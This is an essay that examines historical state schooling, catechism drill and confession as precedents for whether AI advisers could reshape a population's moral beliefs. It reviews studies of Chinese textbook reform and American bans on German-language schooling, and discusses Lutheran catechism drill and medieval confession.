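# Centralized moral instruction in history as a precedent for AI advisers

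## What centralized moral instruction is and why it is compared with AI advice

Centralized moral instruction is an organized effort by one authority to teach a whole population what is right and wrong. States have tried it through compulsory schools, churches through sermons and the training of children, and governments and voluntary movements through campaigns against particular habits. Many people now ask AI systems how they ought to act, and most of them use systems built by a few companies. If earlier authorities changed what whole populations believed about right and wrong, these companies might be able to do the same.

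Centralized moral instruction has three defining features. A single authority, such as a ministry, a church hierarchy or a ruling party, can decide what every teacher under it will teach. The instruction is aimed at everyone in a country or a faith, or at least everyone of a certain age. Its content is moral, meaning that it makes claims about how people ought to live and treat one another. All three features are matters of degree, and few historical cases fit the definition perfectly.

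Schooling is the most familiar form. In 1909 the American educationist Ellwood Cubberley wanted schools to implant in immigrants' children "the Anglo-Saxon conception of righteousness, law and order, and popular government" (quoted in Lang 2007, *The Great Indoctrination Re-construction Project*). China's rewriting of its school politics textbooks in the 2000s is a later example. Religious teaching adds private counsel to the common doctrine. A believer might memorize a catechism (a fixed set of questions and answers on doctrine and conduct) as a child, and later confess to a priest who applied the doctrine to the believer's own acts. Mass campaigns mostly address adults, usually about one practice, through meetings, posters, pledges and broadcasts. These forms overlap. V. T. Thayer, whom Lang also quotes, wrote in 1953 that early American schools were little more than agents of religious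 communities.

Moral instruction differs in principle from law enforcement because it fails if people obey without being persuaded, whereas police can stop a theft without persuading the thief of anything. In practice the two are hard to separate. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill on how well the long-term future might go, gives an example. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US federal government put it under intense legal pressure. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. When a change of belief is credited to teaching, legal penalties may therefore have contributed too.

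Ordinary upbringing differs from centralized moral instruction because no single authority directs it. *On Justification in Moral Education* (Prendergast, 2025) lists parents, playmates, faith leaders, teachers, picture books and television as sources of children's morals. Nobody coordinates these sources, yet nearly all of them discourage lying and hitting. So if a ministry teaches honesty and the children come to value it, the ministry may have added nothing. Commercial persuasion differs in its aim, since advertisers want people to buy something and seldom care what they think about right and wrong. This distinction is less clear for companies that sell AI systems, because the product itself gives moral advice.

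### When instruction becomes indoctrination

Critics of this kind of teaching often call it indoctrination. According to Lang, drawing on a history by Mary Ann Raywid, "indoctrination" and "education" were synonyms until a decade or two into the twentieth century. The word became an accusation when John Dewey and the Progressive education movement objected to implanting beliefs in children. Philosophers of education have since proposed four tests for indoctrination, based on the content of the teaching, its method, the teacher's intention and the outcome for the pupil.

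A family scene that Prendergast takes from the philosopher John White is a hard case for all four. Three-year-old Jason pushes his toddler sister over, and she cries. His mother tells him not to do that, says he has hurt his sister, and suggests a cuddle to make it better. Hardly anyone would call this indoctrination, so any test that classifies it that way is probably too broad.

John Wilson proposed in 1964 that whether teaching counts as indoctrination depends on its content, specifically on whether the beliefs taught are rational. By that test, Jason's mother is not indoctrinating if the rule against hurting people has good grounds, and Hand (2018), in *Moral education and indoctrination*, argues that it does. People are roughly equal in strength, have limited sympathy for strangers and compete for scarce goods, so their groups tend towards conflict unless most members hold themselves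 and each other to a few basic rules. Another version of the content test counts any teaching of an ideology as indoctrination. Ranalli (2022), in *Indoctrination*, objects that ordinary civic education would then count too, since it promotes democracy. The most damaging objection for historical purposes comes from the moral philosopher R. M. Hare, who argued that somebody must already know which doctrine is right to apply the test. Authorities that taught a moral doctrine to a whole people generally thought they did know, so they would have concluded that their teaching was not indoctrination.

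The method test is whether the teacher enables pupils to weigh what they hear. Jason is given a reason, his sister's pain, but a three-year-old has little ability to weigh it, and White himself holds that no further argument is available for why her pain should matter. On a strict reading, the mother fails the test. Thomas Green proposed a fix in the 1960s, using the example of teaching very young children about hot stoves. An adult may instil a belief before the child can reason about it, provided that reasons can support the belief later. This seems right, though it means that nobody can judge a method from a single lesson. Giving reasons also may not prevent indoctrination. Ranalli describes students who still look indoctrinated after learning a doctrine along with arguments for it and rebuttals to the usual challenges.

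Ivan Snook gave the best-known version of the intention test, in which a person indoctrinates by teaching with the intention that pupils believe something "regardless of the evidence". Jason's mother may well be indoctrinating him by this definition, since few parents would be content to see their son argued into cruelty at twenty, however clever the argument. White defines indoctrination more narrowly, as trying to prevent reflection, for instance by isolating pupils from doubters or making the teacher seem infallible. The mother does neither. Casement (1983), in *Another Look At Indoctrination*, denies that intention is necessary and complains that the debate neglects the learner's experience. Intention is also harder to identify in institutions, since the minister, the textbook author and the classroom teacher may all intend different things.

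Hand prefers to judge teaching by its outcome. People who believe something because of evidence will revise it when better evidence arrives. People whom a teacher has "cajoled, bullied or seduced" into a belief mostly will not, whatever the teacher intended. By this test, whether Jason's mother has educated him depends on whether he can later explain what is wrong with cruelty and think through a difficult case, or can only repeat the rule. Ranalli raises the worry that dogmatism about a true belief may be harmless. Someone who refuses to reconsider whether cruelty is wrong has perhaps done nothing amiss.

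The outcome test is practical for comparing schools, churches and AI systems because it can be applied without knowing what the instructor intends or agreeing on which doctrine is true. By this test, indoctrination is teaching that leaves people holding beliefs in a way that resists reasons against them. This definition leaves open whether indoctrination is always wrong. Lang argues that all four tests developed in defence of a liberal ideal, the individual who reasons independently, which not everybody has shared. In 1937 the Catholic writer W. I. McGucken said without apology that Catholic educators indoctrinated their students about God.

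### Why the comparison with AI arises

An AI adviser is an AI system that people consult about what they ought to do or believe, whether or not its makers built it for moral advice. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, which runs a podcast on global problems, that people already ask AI how they should act and use it for political information and therapy. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* that people who discussed dilemmas with a model committed to one moral theory moved towards that theory.

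The broadcaster Tucker Carlson called AI a religion in an interview with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT (transcript in The Singju Post, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s Interview on Tucker Carlson Show*, 2025). Carlson said people look to the technology for guidance, and complained that it has no transparent catechism. Altman replied that OpenAI publishes a "model spec", a long document of rules for its models' behaviour, and that it had consulted hundreds of moral philosophers. He accepted personal accountability for the moral choices in the document, but insisted that ChatGPT should reflect something like a weighted average of humanity's moral views. He said he worried more about small decisions on the model's behaviour, since hundreds of millions of people talk to it every day.

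Anthropic, a competing company, raises a similar concern in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character it wants its Claude models to have. The document warns that a model nudging so many people towards its own views could have "an outsized effect on society" and make opinion more uniform.

AI advice differs from the historical cases in some ways. Pupils have to attend school, while users decide when to consult an AI adviser and about what. There is also no single authority over all AI advisers, so AI advice at present looks more like several rival churches than one established church. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave models from most major providers a standard questionnaire on moral values and found that they relied on different moral foundations from one another and from a representative human sample. Those differences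 grew as the models became more capable.

A more ambitious hope is that much better AI could help humanity find the truth in ethics. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people will reach what they call widespread, accurate and motivational convergence, in which most people with power arrive at a correct view of what makes the future good and want to act on it. They doubt that superintelligent advice alone would bring this about. People start from different intuitions and favour different ways of reflecting, so they could end up far apart without anyone making a mistake of fact or logic. Many would not want open-ended reflection, much as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them only how to carry it out. Others would not act on the result, or would remain self-interested. An argument that might persuade someone after millions of years of thought might not persuade them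 this year, which Moorhouse and MacAskill compare to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest. More fundamentally, they argue that if there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, the correct view would probably seem alien to most people, who might avoid learning it or learn it and remain unmoved. If there are no such facts, they see little reason to expect people's considered values to coincide.

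Most of this discussion concerns people who reflect, with help, and then decide for themselves. But populations have often come to share a morality more directly, by being taught it. If teaching can do this, moral views might become widespread without much reflection. It does not follow that those views would be accurate or would move anyone to act.

### The argument from precedent

An argument from precedent infers how AI advisers will turn out from how past moral instruction turned out. The hopeful version runs as follows.

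- H1. Organized moral instruction has changed what whole populations believe about right and wrong.
- H2. The changes lasted after the teaching stopped.
- H3. AI advisers could teach truer moral content than past instructors did.
- H4. AI advisers resemble past instruction in whatever respects made H1 and H2 true.
- H5. Therefore AI advisers could spread accurate moral belief through whole populations, and it would last.

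The fearful version draws on the same history.

- F1. Past instructors taught grave moral errors.
- F2. They abused the position that their role gave them.
- F3. AI advisers concentrate the same kind of power.
- F4. Therefore grave error and abuse will follow from AI advisers too, on a larger scale.

H5 does not follow without H4, which is easy to leave out. A school may change beliefs because it has children for years, with examinations and classmates who hear the same lesson, and an AI adviser may have none of that. History offers the least evidence on H3. An essay in Forethought's newsletter supports this premise, arguing that philosophically reflective AIs are more likely than the default course of events to reach right answers on important moral questions. Notes to a Forethought podcast record the contrary worry that clever AIs will not necessarily converge on good values, and that people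 could lock in something mediocre if they select against moral conclusions that look weird to them. On F3, Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* adds that concentrated power probably means fewer value systems among the people who shape the future, and so, presumably, fewer people in a position to notice a mistake.

The two versions conflict less than they seem to. H1 and H2 are good news only if what is taught is right. If F1 also holds, people learn something terrible and keep believing it, which is close to the worst possible outcome.

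Testing the premises requires four measures. Uptake, which bears on H1, is how far people come to believe what an authority teaches while the teaching continues. It is easy to overestimate because people have strong reasons to profess the prevailing morality whether or not they believe it, as Moorhouse and MacAskill point out. Durability, which bears on H2, is how long a taught belief lasts after the teaching stops or the authority reverses it. The best evidence on durability comes from comparing cohorts (groups of people who were born or entered school in the same period) that received the teaching with cohorts that just missed it.

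Accuracy is how far the moral claims taught were right, judged by openly stated tests. It bears on H3 and F1. Stating the tests openly matters because, as Moorhouse and MacAskill describe, people today are products of the process that led to modern values, so they naturally find those values better than older ones. A test of accuracy therefore has to measure more than agreement with present values.

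Abuse is the use of the instructor's position to harm, exploit or silence the people taught, or to serve the instructor. It is the subject of F2 and the danger behind F3. It can occur regardless of the results on the other three measures. For example, a priest may teach sound doctrine and still exploit the people who confess to him, and a ministry can jail its critics even if it convinces nobody.

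## State civic education

Schools give a state its best chance of teaching a whole population right from wrong, because the state can make children attend and decide what teachers, textbooks and examinations cover. But a ministry relies on several other people to turn its aims into pupils' beliefs. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen et al., 2017) examines an unusually well-documented example, China's reform of its high-school politics course.

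### From official aim to belief

State civic education usually begins with a document setting out its aims. In 2001 China's Ministry of Education announced that schooling should give students "a correct worldview, a correct view on life, and a correct value system". Later documents specified that students should see the government as bound by law, understand "socialist democracy" under one-party rule, appreciate the state's role in the economy, feel part of a nation that includes all its ethnic groups, and care about the environment.

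Textbook writers then turn the aims into lessons. Cantoni and colleagues counted words in the old and new politics books, which are about the same length. "Democracy" went from 11 appearances to 282 and "election" from 2 to 120, while "market economy" fell from 208 to 67. The textbook writers added a section on orderly and disorderly political participation, in which order depends on the leadership of the Communist Party. They also blamed markets, left alone, for waste and widening income gaps. Tian Xinming, who chaired the committee that rewrote the books, called the writing "an act at the state level".

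A ministry has less control over teachers than over textbooks. Each Chinese province adopted the new textbooks once it had trained its teachers and prepared supplementary materials. Under the reform, teachers were also supposed to hold more discussions and rely less on memorization. That change failed, and students under the old and new curricula described much the same teaching.

Examinations give teachers and pupils a reason to take the official content seriously. In China the main one is the *gaokao*, the university entrance examination. Cantoni and colleagues found a matching change in the examination syllabus for every textbook change they studied. However, examinations can only test whether pupils know the approved answer, not whether they believe it.

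Daily ritual, such as saluting a flag or reciting a pledge, requires even less thought. Pupils profess a loyalty in front of their classmates, usually without hearing any argument for it. We have little good evidence on how much ritual adds to the effect of lessons. The Chinese study compares pupils who had different textbooks and does not measure school ceremonies, so it cannot provide that evidence.

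### Condorcet's limit and Mill's charge

Europeans were already arguing about whether a state should teach morality when revolutionary France planned its first national schools. In *Cinq mémoires sur l'instruction publique* (1791), five essays on public instruction, the mathematician and philosopher Condorcet distinguished instruction, meaning knowledge and skills, from education, which also includes political, moral and religious opinions. He argued that the state should provide instruction and leave the rest to families, mainly because people who enter adult life with opinions the state gave them as children are not free, even if they feel free.

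Condorcet thought schools could teach moral principles based on reason and on feelings that everyone shares, so long as they kept these separate from religion. He also thought a teacher could explain the constitution as a fact, the law that citizens must currently obey. But he warned that a teacher who presents it as a truth to revere is founding a political religion, and that pupils will grow up unable to judge it.

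Condorcet considered the objection that parents indoctrinate children too. He replied that family prejudices are a natural part of social life and that good instruction can correct them, whereas prejudices taught by public authority are a form of tyranny. This answer is reasonable if families differ from one another, but weaker if nearly all of them share the same prejudice, since instruction confined to Condorcet's limit might then leave it uncorrected.

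Others in the Revolution wanted the reverse. In July 1793 Robespierre presented the Convention, the revolutionary assembly, with a plan by Louis-Michel Le Peletier, who had died earlier that year. The Académie de Besançon's *EDUCATION contre INSTRUCTION* (2023) reproduces a passage in which Le Peletier asks whether parents may decline the public upbringing of their children, and answers that both principle and the public interest require everyone to take part.

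In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill made the best-known charge against state schooling. He called a general state education "a mere contrivance for moulding people to be exactly like one another", in whatever mould pleased the dominant power in government. He would have allowed state schools as one experiment among many competing ones. He still wanted the state to require every child to be educated and to help poor parents pay, and he would have enforced the requirement through public examinations restricted to facts. On disputed religious or political questions, examiners could ask what opinions people had held and on what grounds, but not which opinion was true. The *gaokao* syllabus, with its section on the "significance and necessity of rule of law", is close to what he feared.

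Mill's charge is partly a prediction that state schools will succeed in making people alike. Neither he nor Condorcet could measure whether they do.

### How the Chinese study measured uptake

Governments tend to rewrite textbooks when much else is changing, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the lessons. Nazi schooling, for example, coincided with a transformation of the whole society. China's reform avoided much of this problem because provinces adopted the new textbooks in different years between 2004 and 2010. Within a province, only students entering high school switched. Students one year ahead kept the old textbooks and took an examination based on them.

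In 2013 Cantoni and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates from 29 provinces who had entered high school between 2006 and 2009. About 94% picked the textbook cover that the researchers expected for their province and year of entry, so the reform had evidently reached classrooms on schedule.

The researchers compared adjacent cohorts using a method called difference in differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that students rate their trust in officials from 1 to 5. In province A, the average rises from 3.0 in the last cohort with the old books to 3.3 in the first cohort with the new ones. In province B, which keeps the old books, the average for the same two cohorts rises from 3.2 to 3.3. The estimated effect of the new books is the difference between these increases, 0.3 minus 0.1, or 0.2. Looking only at A would overstate the effect, and comparing only the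 two later cohorts, which both average 3.3, would miss it.

The study applies this reasoning to all provinces and cohorts at once, with the equation

y = γ(cohort) + δ(province) + β × New + ε

where y is a student's answer, γ captures whatever is common to a cohort across the country, and δ captures whatever is constant within a province. New equals 1 for students who had the new books and 0 for the others, ε is individual variation, and β is the effect of the curriculum. The method assumes that without the reform, attitudes in different provinces would have changed in parallel. That assumption is plausible here. Cohorts before the switch showed almost no sign of drifting towards the government's views, and the change came abruptly with the first cohort to use the new books.

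### What the new textbooks changed

The main results appear below. A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely students' answers vary. The p-value is the probability of finding an effect at least this large by chance if the curriculum had none.

| Outcome | Effect of the new curriculum | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government officials | +0.25 SD | 0.006 |
| Belief that officials are honest and civic-minded | +0.16 SD | 0.015 |
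| Belief that China is democratic | +0.21 SD | 0.004 |
| Doubt about unconstrained democracy | +0.16 SD | 0.067 |
| Doubt about free markets | +8.7 percentage points | 0.034 |
| Feeling Chinese rather than a world citizen | +0.05 on a 5-point scale | 0.51 |
| Inclusive view of ethnic minorities | +0.06 SD | 0.40 |
| Support for environmental protection | −0.16 SD | 0.10 |
| Avoiding stocks and bonds | +0.21 SD | 0.006 |
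| Political activity | +0.08 SD | 0.38 |
| Having worked with minority students | +0.2 percentage points | 0.96 |

Students' views of officials, Chinese democracy and markets moved as the government intended. Their trust in banks, charities and people in general did not change, which suggests that the books specifically affected trust in the state. National identity did not change significantly, and environmental attitudes moved in the opposite direction to the one the government intended, though this shift could have been due to chance. Students with the new books were less likely to own stocks, in line with their doubts about markets, but they were not detectably more active in politics.

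These effects are real but moderate. If trust follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen student with the new books would trust officials more than a randomly chosen student with the old books about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the books had no effect. Answers about trust still covered the full range from 1 to 5, so the new books were far from making students exactly alike. Mill could reply that both groups had spent their whole childhood in state schools. The study compares one official curriculum with another, so it doesn't measure how much the earlier one had already shaped the students.

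The persuasion rate, another measure of the effect's size, is the share of students who adopted a view because of the new books, out of those who would not otherwise have held it. The median rate across all the questions was 8%, and more than a quarter of the questions had rates above 20%. Cantoni and colleagues compare this with estimates of 3 to 8% for the effect of Fox News on American viewers. In an earlier summary for VoxEU, a site where economists present their research, they put the textbook figure at around 20%.

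Answers to the survey questions closest to personal morality changed least. Students with the new books thought officials were more honest, but they were not measurably more likely to call paying a bribe unacceptable, and their willingness to pay for environmental protection did not rise. The study is therefore good evidence that schools can change what people believe about their institutions, but only weak evidence for the broader premise H1, that teaching can change a population's sense of right and wrong.

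The study surveyed undergraduates at Peking University, which admits students who excelled at learning this kind of material. That may exaggerate the effect, but the university's students also have a reputation for being liberal and critical of the government, which may reduce it. Only 18.6% of undergraduates responded. The researchers later recruited 347 of those who had not. In this group, the effect had the same direction as in the original sample on 8 of 12 measures, but the effect on doubt about unconstrained democracy reversed.

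Students may also have given safe answers. The survey was private and avoided taboo subjects, and 65% of respondents rated their trust in local government at 3 or below, so many were evidently willing to be critical. But the new books may still have taught some students what they ought to say. The results are also statistically weaker than they appear in the table. When the researchers used a more cautious method that allows for similarities among students from the same province, the p-values rose to 0.062 for trust and 0.074 for markets.

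Finally, even the oldest respondents had left school less than four years earlier, and all of them still lived under the government that wrote the books. The study therefore measures whether students adopted the views they were taught, but provides little evidence of whether those views last.

### The ban on German in American schools

Civic education can also produce backlash, a change in the opposite direction to the one taught. *Backlash* (Fouka 2016) examines a case from the American states that restricted foreign languages in schools during and after the First World War. German immigrants had built a large network of private and church schools that taught in German. In 1919 Ohio and Indiana specifically banned German from elementary schools, including private ones. Supporters of the bans expected the children to grow up more American.

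Fouka compared Ohio and Indiana with their neighbours Michigan and Kentucky, which had no such law. From the 1920 census she took 30,987 men and boys born between 1880 and 1916 to German parents in counties along the state borders, and she found 14,593 of them in the 1930 or 1940 census. She again used difference in differences, testing whether the gap between those young enough to be in school under the ban and those already too old for it was different in Ohio and Indiana than in Michigan and Kentucky.

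People who were of school age under the ban later gave their children more distinctively German names. The shift was about as large as the difference between the names Ted and Adelbert. Using separate army records, Fouka also found that the men affected by the ban were about 7 percentage points less likely to volunteer in the Second World War. The average rate for their age group was 13%. Volunteering is a fairly demanding test of loyalty for men whose parents came from the enemy country.

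The finding on marriage is less convincing. In Fouka's initial estimates, the ban appeared to increase marriage outside the group. Affected men appeared 7 to 9 percentage points more likely to marry within it only after Fouka adjusted for the number of potential German partners. Warren's *English-Only Education and Immigrant Integration* gives a much smaller figure for the same study, about 1 point on a base of 40%.

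Mobs were attacking German-Americans when the ban was passed, so resentment of this persecution, rather than the ban, might explain the results. Fouka answers that the campaigns against German were about equally intense in the neighbouring states, and that largely accidental reasons led Ohio but not Michigan to pass a ban. Hostility also peaked around the war and then declined, so it should not have affected the youngest especially. This makes the ban the likelier cause, though with only four states it is hard to rule out other explanations. The case also concerns the language of teaching more than its moral content.

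Warren reports that Adriana Lleras-Muney and Allison Shertzer studied English-only laws from the same period across many immigrant groups and found little average effect on children's literacy, time in school or service in the army. The children were becoming American quickly anyway. Fouka studied only the group that the laws were mainly aimed at, so both findings could be right.

### How common such aims are

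China in the 2000s and the American Midwest in 1919 had very different governments, but both used schools to make loyal citizens. Agustina Paglayan, a political scientist, argues in *Raised to Obey* (2024) that this was the main reason Western states set up mass primary schooling. Dinas writes in *Implications of "Raised to Obey" for the study of autocracies* that Paglayan rejects industrialization, democratic ideals and the wish to spread literacy as the principal causes. Elites feared the masses and hoped schools would turn "unruly" and "morally flawed" lower-class children into well-behaved adults. According to a passage Kling quotes in *Obedience School*, episodes of mass violence persuade elites that repression and redistribution cannot keep order by themselves, so they become more willing to pay for primary schools.

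Scholars disagree about how much Paglayan's account explains. Matus (2025), in *Is Education Always a Form of Dominance?*, contrasts it with accounts in which democratization, industry and military rivalry pushed states to build schools to improve people's skills. Giuliano, Reich and Riboni, in *What Motivates Leaders to Invest in Nation-Building?*, are closer to Paglayan and also argue that rulers invest in forming a nation when they feel threatened. A government's motive does not determine whether its lessons are true or whether pupils believe them.

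Paglayan's argument extends to present-day democracies. *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools*, Zimmerman's 2025 review of the book in Education Next, describes a recent example. After the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, Donald Trump convened a "1776 Commission" to promote patriotic education, and politicians elsewhere in the country passed measures against teaching "divisive concepts". American states had earlier used schools to teach temperance. In Paglayan's view, autocracies teach unquestioning loyalty while democracies teach people to express dissent by voting instead of violence, and both want citizens to obey. Zimmerman objects that some protests threaten rules that everyone needs to live together. The objection seems fair, because teaching people to vote instead of riot may be sound moral instruction even though it also serves the government.

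A recent dataset, Varieties of Indoctrination (V-Indoc), lets researchers compare such efforts across 160 countries from 1945 to 2021. It has 27 indicators and draws on 760 country experts (Neundorf, 2023, *Varieties of Indoctrination (V-Indoc) Dataset Available for Download*). The indicators include how centralized the school system is, how political the curriculum is, how far the state controls teachers, and how much schools and the media promote patriotism (V-Dem, *Varieties of Indoctrination*).

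The dataset defines "indoctrination" as any deliberate effort by a regime to form citizens who support its principles, and counts liberal democracy as one of the doctrines a regime may teach. By that definition, nearly every state with public schools indoctrinates to some degree, and states differ in how hard they try and how much disagreement they allow in class. This definition is much broader than the outcome test, under which teaching is indoctrination only if it leaves people resistant to contrary reasons. The experts judge what states do, so their scores do not show whether pupils come to believe what they are taught.

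### What decides uptake in schools

Emphasis in the textbook matters less than one might expect. The new Chinese books mentioned "environmental protection" only four times, which may be one reason students' environmental attitudes did not improve. Cantoni and colleagues also suggest that students saw environmental protection as conflicting with economic growth, another official priority. But appearances of the phrase for the Chinese ethnic group rose from 1 to 100, and students' sense of identity hardly changed.

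Political instruction probably changes students' beliefs more when they are tested on it in a high-stakes exam. Humanities students faced the politics material in the main *gaokao*, whereas science students took a less important test on it. The new textbooks raised belief that China is democratic by about 0.5 SD among humanities students and 0.2 SD among science students. Doubt about markets rose by 21 percentage points among humanities students and about 4 among science students. Both groups are small enough that chance could explain much of the gap, and they may have differed in other ways, such as their interest in politics.

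Access to other opinions made less difference than Condorcet or Mill might have hoped. Students who followed foreign media held different views on average, but the new books shifted their views about as much as other students'. This may be partly because the books taught facts as well as doctrine. For example, students who used them were about 8 percentage points more likely to know that villagers elect their village head, which could make China look more democratic even to a sceptical reader.

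Fouka's *Language policies in education and the possibility of identity backlash* (2023) reviews successes in nineteenth-century France and in Catalonia, and backlash against secular schooling in Turkey and Germanization in Prussia. She concludes that schools are more likely to form a national identity when minorities can realistically meet the state's demands, when they benefit from joining the majority, and when the state enforces the policy strictly. More schooling is no substitute for these conditions. Her earlier paper notes that in Kenya, additional education under a nationalist curriculum left girls more alienated from politics and, if anything, more attached to their tribe.

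Much also depends on what children learn at home. Fouka explains the German case with a model in which parents who value their culture work harder to pass it on when schools stop doing so. Her evidence includes German communities' use of Sunday schools after the bans. The backlash was also stronger where Germans were a small minority and parents could not rely on neighbours' children to keep the culture alive. Most families had less to defend against the Chinese lessons on elections and state industry, which may be why those lessons met less resistance. Within Ohio and Indiana, the ban affected children with two German parents most. The backlash was weaker among those with only one, and on some measures the ban seems to have made them more American, as its supporters had hoped.

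## Catechism, confession and pastoral authority

Families can undo what schools teach, as many German-American parents did after the language bans of 1919. The German states that became Lutheran in the sixteenth century tried to prevent this by recruiting parents as teachers. Pastors in church, schoolmasters in class and fathers at home were all to drill the same short text in the same words. The Catholic Church also reached everyone, but through confession. From 1215 it required all believers to confess their sins to a priest at least once a year, and the priest advised each person privately about their own sins. An AI adviser is more like the priest, because it answers one person's question about their own situation.

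### The same words for everyone

In the late 1520s, inspectors toured the parishes of Saxony to find out what people knew of their religion. Luther, who was one of them, reported in *Luther's Preface to the Small Catechism* (1529) that villagers who called themselves Christians could not recite the Lord's Prayer, the Creed or the Ten Commandments, and that many pastors were unfit to teach them. In response, he wrote a catechism short enough for anyone to learn by heart.

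Luther told preachers to choose one version of each text and never change a syllable. He thought "young and simple people" become confused if their teacher puts things one way this year and another way the next. Pupils should first learn the words, then the meaning, one commandment at a time, before moving on to a longer catechism. Luther did allow pastors to vary the emphasis. He wanted them to press the commandment against stealing on craftsmen, merchants, farmers and servants, among whom he thought dishonesty was common, and the commandment to honour parents on children and common people, to make them obedient and peaceable.

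The reformers' confidence that repetition could improve character came from an ancient theory of habit. In *Capturing Hearts and Minds in the German Reformation*, the historian Gerald Strauss traces the theory to Aristotle, who held that people become just by doing just acts. According to the theory, the senses deliver impressions, memory stores them, judgement weighs them and the will acts. Repeating the same kind of act trains the will until the person is inclined to act that way unprompted. Philip Melanchthon, Luther's colleague at Wittenberg, set out the theory in a 1540 textbook. He argued that teachers could train conscience too, because it consists of knowing good from bad, judging particular acts, and feeling joy or pain about them. In this theory, a child who at first recites and keeps the commandments only because an adult insists should eventually want to keep them.

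This was hard to reconcile with Luther's theology. In 1517 he had called nearly all of Aristotle's *Ethics* an enemy of grace, and in 1523 he wrote that rulers could make people obey "with the mouth and the hand" but could not compel the heart. Strauss thinks the riots and peasant revolts of the mid-1520s changed the reformers' minds about how much they could leave to preaching and individual conscience.

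In his preface to the catechism, Luther wrote that nobody should force anyone to believe, but that people must know what counts as right and wrong where they live, just as a resident of a town must know and observe its laws even if he is a rogue at heart. Luther wanted pastors to bar those who refused to learn from Communion and from being godparents. Parents and employers were to deny them food and drink, and warn them that the prince would expel them from the country. Such threats might well get people to recite a text, but by Luther's own reasoning they could not make anyone believe it.

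Governments soon took over the programme. In *The Social Function of Schools in the Lutheran Reformation in Germany* (1988), Strauss describes the school regulations they issued. Württemberg's regulations of 1559 were a model for many others. Every school used the same books. Boys in the Latin schools recited part of the catechism before going home at noon and again in the evening, were examined on it every Friday, and answered questions on the sermons. In 1578 David Chytraeus, a theologian at Rostock, described the same drill for homes in Mecklenburg, where fathers were to have their children and servants recite before school, work or meals.

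Most school plans did not mention private Bible reading. Strauss explains that after the turmoil of the 1520s, the authorities considered its results unpredictable. The catechism, by contrast, supplied both the questions and the correct answers.

### What the inspectors found

Lutheran governments repeatedly sent inspectors from parish to parish to question pastors and villagers, a practice known as visitation. Strauss drew on the many reports from these visits in his 1978 book *Luther's House of Learning* and concluded that the programme had failed. He wrote that a century of Protestantism had brought "little or no change in the common religious conscience" or in how ordinary people lived.

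Much of Strauss's evidence concerns magic. In 1594, inspectors in the Wiesbaden area complained that hardly anyone there began or avoided anything without a blessing or spell. Villagers in trouble consulted a soothsayer or a wise woman instead of the pastor. Strauss blamed the failure partly on the message, since people heard from the same pulpit that their efforts could not save them and that they must try harder to be good. He also thought the church had lost popular support as it grew more bureaucratic and closer to ruling groups.

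Later town records also show how shallow the learning could be. Friedrichs (1982), in *Whose House of Learning?*, mentions that in 1683 the council of Nördlingen complained about parents who took their children out of school once they could recite the catechism, before they understood it. The council ordered children and young adults to attend Sunday lectures on it. Frankfurt already had such lectures, and that year the children there were so unruly that the preachers asked for soldiers to keep them quiet.

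Other historians have disputed Strauss's verdict, first by questioning the reliability of his evidence. Inspectors were looking for faults and had little to write about parishes where all was well. They were also educated men with high expectations. Friedrichs observes that Strauss relies on the same elite for both the programme's aims and the judgement that it failed, although he admits that Strauss's argument is hard to refute.

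Another objection is that Strauss set the standard too high. He asked whether the Reformation had made all people "think, feel, and act as Christians". *The Opposition to Roman Law and the Reformation in Germany* (1993), an essay reviewing his later work, replies that Luther never sought a moral transformation of society, since he taught that believers remain sinners all their lives. This defends Luther's theology well, but it is less convincing as a defence of the schools, whose founders did hope that early training would shape character for life.

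The inspectors' reports also vary by place. James Kittelson studied those from the villages around Strasbourg and found a much better picture there, in which most villagers attended church and most children learned the catechism. According to *Die Visitationen der Straßburger Kirchenpräsidenten*, the reports on one of these villages, Nonnenweier, form a long series ending in 1660, so historians can follow changes there over time. Geoffrey Parker, who reviewed the whole dispute in 1992, stressed that results differed greatly across Europe and that many areas lacked capable clergy.

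The date of an inspection also matters. Burnett (2000), in *Basel's Rural Pastors as Mediators of Confessional and Social Discipline*, studied the countryside around Basel, which was Protestant but not Lutheran. In 1549 only seven of its 27 rural pastors had attended a university. By 1586 the church council was debating whether to consider two candidates who lacked a master's degree. An edict of 1543 had ordered monthly catechism services, but pastors apparently ignored it. Monthly services became established only around 1588, so an inspector in the 1550s would have measured the effects of teaching that had barely begun.

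Basel also provides some support for Luther's advice never to change a syllable. After the church there altered its standard texts, a senior pastor reported in 1601 that his congregation still recited the Commandments, the Creed and the Lord's Prayer in the old wording, evidently because drill had fixed it in their memories. Another pastor had some success teaching the new version to the young.

Its effect on their beliefs is harder to tell. Burnett cites Bernard Vogler's finding that most Protestants in the Palatinate, a territory on the Rhine, conformed at least outwardly, but Vogler warned that this did not mean they had taken Protestant values to heart. According to a review in The Christian Century, however, the historians Raymond Mentzer, Keith Luria and Margo Todd argue that piety and daily life were radically different for many people fifty years after Luther.

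On balance, "failure" is too strong a word for the results. Where trained pastors taught regularly and checked what people knew, most children probably learned the text. There is little good evidence that they adopted its morality. The use of magic is a poor test of that, because a villager who paid a wise woman to cure a cow might still have believed that theft was wrong. In 1988 Strauss stated his own conclusion more cautiously, writing that it could be argued from the reports that schooling changed habits less than its founders had expected.

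### How a confession worked

*Specialization and Rent-Seeking in Moral Enforcement* (Arruñada, 2009) recounts that early Christian communities expelled serious wrongdoers unless they confessed publicly and accepted harsh penances, which they could usually do only once in a lifetime. Over the centuries before 1215, confession became private and repeatable, and penances became milder. From the twelfth century, the Church advised priests to negotiate a penance that the sinner would accept.

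In 1215 the Fourth Lateran Council, an assembly of bishops called by Pope Innocent III, made confession an annual duty for every Christian old enough to understand it. Anyone who failed to confess could lose the right to enter a church and to have a Christian burial. The council told priests to act like a skilled doctor, asking about the circumstances of the sinner and the sin before choosing a remedy. It also forbade them to reveal what they heard.

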